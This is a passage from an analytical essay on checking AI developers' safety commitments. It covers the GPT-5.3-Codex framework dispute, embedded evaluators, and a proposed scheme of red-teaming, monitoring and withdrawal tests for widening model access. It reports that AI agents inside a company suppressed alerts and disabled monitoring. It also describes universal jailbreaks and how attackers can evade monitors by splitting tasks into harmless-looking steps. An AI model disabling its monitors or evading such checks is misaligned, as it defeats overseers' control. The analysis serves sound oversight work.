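Some of the criteria require something very close to a checkable precondition. If a model reaches a stated level of danger in tests, its safeguards must reach a stated level of effectiveness, or the company must pause. OpenAI scored highest on the part of the rating that covers these thresholds, with 28 percent. Many policies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining how to measure them.

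The scores have several limits. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so 34 percent does not mean Anthropic manages a third of its risks. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its policy that was rated. SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third. Rankings also depend on what the raters count. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, but another group, AI Lab Watch, considered a wider range of safety practices and gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

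Stelling and colleagues rated only the text of the policies, which is the main limit on using their scores to check implementation. A policy could score well for having a threshold even if the threshold were too high to catch anything dangerous. A company could raise its score to 54 percent by copying clauses, without changing anything else it does.

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's conduct without special access. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft policy before finalizing it. Grok 4's cybersecurity results exceeded the thresholds in the draft, but an evaluator who read only the final version would find no threshold that the model had crossed.

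### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework. The group said the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

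OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said these safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over extended periods (long-range autonomy), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous, but a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode said it did not look ambiguous to him.

An evaluator should separate what the rule required from what OpenAI had in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on internal use. If the rule applied to every model rated High in cybersecurity, the evidence suggests that the precondition was not met.

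OpenAI took the release to depend on the model lacking long-range autonomy, but it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. The same system card describes the model's cybersecurity results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it keep making progress after tens of hours. Neither observation proves that the model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards, because OpenAI had not defined how much was enough. The verdict on this version of the condition is "not shown".

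OpenAI also applied different standards to cybersecurity and autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity without definitive proof, because it could not rule out that level of ability. For autonomy, it treated the lack of a demonstration as enough to conclude that the safeguards were not required. If it had applied the more cautious standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

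OpenAI published its clarification on the day of the release. An evaluator should judge the release by the wording in force before the clarification, even though OpenAI may have intended the clarified meaning all along. A written waiver would have been easier to check, because OpenAI would have stated in it which safeguard was missing and why it thought it could proceed.

### What the law requires

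California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids misleading statements about whether they comply. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a commitment like "we may consider pausing" than one that specifies a number.

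In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is now the company's official framework under California's SB 53. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce under the law than it was in February.

The newer document also serves as a public summary of the framework OpenAI uses under the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models. In it, OpenAI commits to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. For the European code only, it also commits to write and carry out a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework that it finds. These commitments are useful, but OpenAI does the assessment itself and says that it "may"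 consult outside experts, including independent evaluators.

In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny that he was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. His November lawsuit centres on the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it has added and the reports it has published. The case could establish what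 OpenAI did before the attack, but a verdict could take years, and OpenAI will have widened access to other models by then.

A regulator could instead decide before each release whether to allow it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that regulators eventually authorise risky models based on independent tests, and require more tests or safeguards if the results are not good enough. The US nuclear regulator clears new reactors to load fuel in a similar way.

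### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Six large technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages the use of external auditors or evaluators.

So far, Anthropic has gone further. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove certain details, such as customer data, but METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with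 the removal. Evaluators with less access have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. OpenAI had earlier dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), which reproduces a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an evaluator who depends on interviews will learn less if employees are afraid to talk.

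Access during development matters because some failures happen long before a release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident did occur during OpenAI's internal testing.

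An embedded evaluator could also settle questions that outsiders had to leave as "not shown" for GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator could look for OpenAI's unpublished threshold for each safeguard, compare it with the test results, and report whether OpenAI set the threshold before it knew the results.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security specialist who says that six people cannot audit a company of this kind and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. But they could check a random sample instead of reading everything. If METR chose 300 safety decisions at random and found that Anthropic had followed its rules in all of them, it could be fairly confident that violations occurred in no more than about 1 percent of such decisions. It would still need to examine every decision to widen access, because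 these are few and matter most, and a random sample could easily miss them.

The evaluator's financial ties to the company are a harder problem. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its work as an evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that could lose a larger contract has a reason to soften a bad finding, though Accenture may still do excellent work.

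### From 50 organisations to 5,000 accounts

Suppose a developer has given a powerful model to 50 vetted organisations and wants to open it to 5,000 accounts. The following design is an illustration, and its numbers are starting points, not established standards. The people who check the preconditions do not report to the managers who want to expand.

| Precondition | Evidence | Threshold | Verifier | Expiry |
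|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users are eligible | Checks of identity, employer and purpose against records the applicant did not supply | None ineligible among 3,000 accounts chosen at random | An outside firm whose fee does not depend on the result | 6 months |
| The model resists misuse | Attacks on the complete system by people who have beaten similar safeguards | No method that works on every test request in 1,500 hours | Independent testers or a government institute | 3 months, or any change to the model or safeguards |
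| Monitoring works | Simulated attacks from ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff | All 60 flagged within an hour | An embedded evaluator | 3 months, or any change to the model or monitor |
| Staff respond quickly | Surprise drills, including nights and weekends | The account suspended within an hour of the flag in all 30 drills | An embedded evaluator, using system logs | 3 months |
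| The developer can withdraw access | A rehearsal that moves every account back to an older model | No account can reach the new model after 15 minutes | An embedded evaluator who tries the accounts | 6 months, or any new way to reach the model |

All five conditions must hold, because even excellent monitoring is of little use if nobody can suspend an account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses a similar rule to sort AI systems into three levels of access. It rates each system on its abilities, autonomy, use and possible consequences, and sets the level by the most worrying rating.

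If a condition fails, the developer either waits or, where the evidence supports it, opens fewer accounts than planned. Only a board member with no responsibility for sales can grant a waiver. It must be in writing, with a reason and an expiry date, and the evaluator must receive it before access widens.

### How many accounts need checking?

Suppose the developer checks 300 of the 5,000 accounts and finds none ineligible. By the rule of three, up to about 1 percent could still be ineligible, or 50 accounts. If the developer can tolerate only 5, the limit must be 0.1 percent, and

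3/0.001 = 3,000 clean checks

The rule assumes an unlimited number of accounts. With only 5,000, about 2,000 checks that found no ineligible accounts would be enough if the reviewers made no mistakes. If they recognised only 80 percent of ineligible accounts, the developer would need about 2,500. Checking 3,000 leaves some margin for error.

The test is also strict. If only 2 of the 5,000 accounts were ineligible, well within the limit, a sample of 3,000 would find at least one 84 percent of the time. With a limit this tight, the developer would do better to vet every applicant before opening an account, then use the sample to check how well the vetting works. If the reviewers find an ineligible account, the developer should close it, find out how it got through, fix the cause and draw a new sample.

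Eligibility can also change after the check. An employee may leave a hospital but keep the password, or someone may sell an account, so the evidence expires after six months.

### Why early users may not resemble later ones

The first 50 organisations provide much weaker evidence. Even if all of them were eligible, by the rule of three, up to 6 percent of the next 5,000 accounts, or 300, could be ineligible. That figure also assumes that the new users will resemble the first 50, and they probably won't. The developer chose the first 50 carefully, perhaps because it already knew them. They have reputations to lose and know that the developer is watching them. A criminal has little chance of joining such a group and may not bother to apply until access becomes easier.

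An intermediate stage would help. The developer could randomly choose 500 of the applicants who pass the checks for the larger stage and admit them first. These users would resemble the other 4,500 much more closely than the original organisations did. However, a criminal who was chosen could behave well throughout this stage and attack once the developer had relaxed.

### Testing resistance to misuse

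The 1,500-hour threshold also comes from the rule of three. If testers find no universal jailbreak (a method that works on every test request) in 1,500 hours, the average time to find one is probably at least 500 hours. Five criminals each working 40 hours a week would reach 500 hours in two and a half weeks, so passing the test would give the developer some time to notice an attack but would not rule one out.

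OpenAI's tests before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex show that such a threshold could stop a release. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the system that monitors conversations for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI decided to release the model anyway, because it had other safeguards and expected to fix the problems. In the illustration, a single universal jailbreak against the complete system would keep access closed.

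Testers' skill can matter more than the hours they spend. OpenAI observed that more skilled teams succeeded sooner and some less skilled teams never did. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, its method succeeded on about 78 percent of the requests in OpenAI's test set. A developer that hired inexperienced testers could record 1,500 hours without a success, so the threshold should require testers who have beaten similar safeguards.

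### Monitoring, response and withdrawal

OpenAI monitors cybersecurity conversations in two steps. One program picks out those related to cybersecurity, and another decides whether they are dangerous. OpenAI set the first to catch at least 90 percent of relevant material. On deliberately difficult examples, the second caught 77.8 percent of dangerous prompts and 88.8 percent of dangerous responses. If the two programs made independent mistakes, together they would catch about 80 percent of such responses:

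0.90 × 0.888 ≈ 0.80

A long attack gives the monitor many chances to detect it. If the monitor had an 80 percent chance of catching each dangerous response, independently of the others, an attack that needed five of them would go undetected only about 1 time in 3,000. But an attacker can break a task into steps that each look harmless, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has not studied this risk enough. At least some of the 60 simulated attacks should therefore be broken up this way. Even if the monitor flags all 60, it could still miss up to about 5 percent of similar attacks.

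The evaluator should also confirm that the monitor is switched on, because it may have been disabled since it passed its test. California's lawsuit cites an October report by OpenAI that AI agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

A flag is useful only if someone acts on it, so the design includes a separate test of the response. Even after thirty successful drills, up to about 10 percent of responses could still take longer than an hour. The drills need to happen at night and on weekends because an attacker can choose when to start.

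To withdraw a model, the developer needs another one to move its users to. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company redirects suspicious cybersecurity traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model, GPT-5.2. The same method could keep 5,000 accounts working while staff investigate a fault. Managers will hesitate to withdraw the new model if doing so would shut down a hospital's software, so the rehearsal should also confirm that the older model can take over.

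### Keeping the evidence up to date

A developer may change its model and safeguards several times between tests. OpenAI's red-teamers tested the monitor with earlier models, not with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also changed the monitor's settings a few times during the tests, and the results rest on an earlier version of its rules about which requests are dangerous. OpenAI thought the newer model was unlikely to change the results much. That may be right, but a precondition should apply to the version that people will use.

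A safety case, the structured argument introduced earlier, can help show which evidence needs replacing. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers commonly make: that a model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. New tools could give a model new abilities, a new jailbreak could defeat the safeguards, and further training could change the model's behaviour. If the safety case lists these events in advance, staff will know which part to test again when one occurs.

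OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. It records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. For models covered by EU law, it promises to update its report if something, such as a serious incident, materially undermines the reasoning. For its most capable models, it will also decide every six months whether an update is necessary. It can skip the update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

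That exception saves work if the new model arrives on time, but launches get delayed and people may keep using the old model afterwards. An expiry date is safer because access shrinks automatically unless someone renews the evidence. If the tests of resistance expire on 1 March and nobody has repeated them, the developer would cut access back to the original 50 organisations on 2 March, provided the evidence for that stage was still valid.

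### What transfers badly from social programmes

Unlike most patients at a clinic, some AI users try to defeat the safeguards. If vetting catches 90 percent of false applications, a criminal who applies ten times under different names has about a 65 percent chance of getting access, assuming the attempts are independent. The evaluator should therefore measure how often persistent attackers succeed, as well as how often single false applications do. Attackers can also read published test results and avoid whatever the developer tested.

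Secrecy also makes checking harder. An inspector can usually report that a clinic had no drug without helping anyone to harm patients, but publishing the details of a jailbreak could make it easier to use. Developers also have trade secrets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other private information, but could decide what private information METR disclosed. METR could therefore see more than the public, but each developer could keep embarrassing details private.

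Before testing begins, a developer could give the evaluator a dated document listing its thresholds. The evaluator could then publish whether each condition was met, when it was tested and whether the developer had changed the threshold, while keeping dangerous details private.

The design does not work if the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then run a copy that the developer can't monitor or withdraw, as with GPT-2. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with less than $200 of computing power. Tests of the original model are therefore weak evidence of how safe a modified copy would be.

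Releasing a model's weights has benefits, such as letting people keep their data private and study the model independently. But nobody can recall the copies, so the main precondition should be that the model would be acceptably safe even after someone removed its safeguards. An expiry date cannot help, and the developer must be confident that the model meets this precondition before the first download.

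### The burden on legitimate users

Checks can exclude or interrupt many people who intend no harm. If the developer wrongly suspended a random 1 percent of accounts each month, about 11 percent of users, or some 570 of the 5,000, would lose access at least once over a year.

Even an accurate monitor can be wrong about most of the responses it flags if dangerous responses are rare. Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 88.8 percent of dangerous responses and 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million responses, it would flag 888 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92 percent of its flags would be mistakes. These mistakes can also reduce safety, because staff who review thousands of harmless responses may take longer to find a real attack.

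The response to a flag should depend on the strength of the evidence. A developer might switch a user to a less capable model for that task after one ambiguous request, while a sustained attack would justify suspending the account. OpenAI uses graduated responses for GPT-5.3-Codex, from warnings to bans. It expects its monitoring to redirect only a very small share of traffic to an older model.

Vetting can also favour large companies. An independent security researcher may have no employer to confirm their identity, even though they are the kind of person who would use the model to find and report flaws. The developer should have someone else review a random sample of rejected applications. If 40 of 200 applicants turn out to be eligible, the developer is rejecting many people it should admit and needs to accept other kinds of evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws.

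Requiring more documents will not necessarily make the checks more reliable. Like the signed forms in the fentanyl programme, a passport and a statement of purpose can be genuine even if the person does not meet the condition that matters. For example, a criminal can have a valid passport and an ordinary job. The simulated attacks and drills are harder to pass with paperwork alone, because the evaluator watches whether the staff catch an attacker and cut off access.
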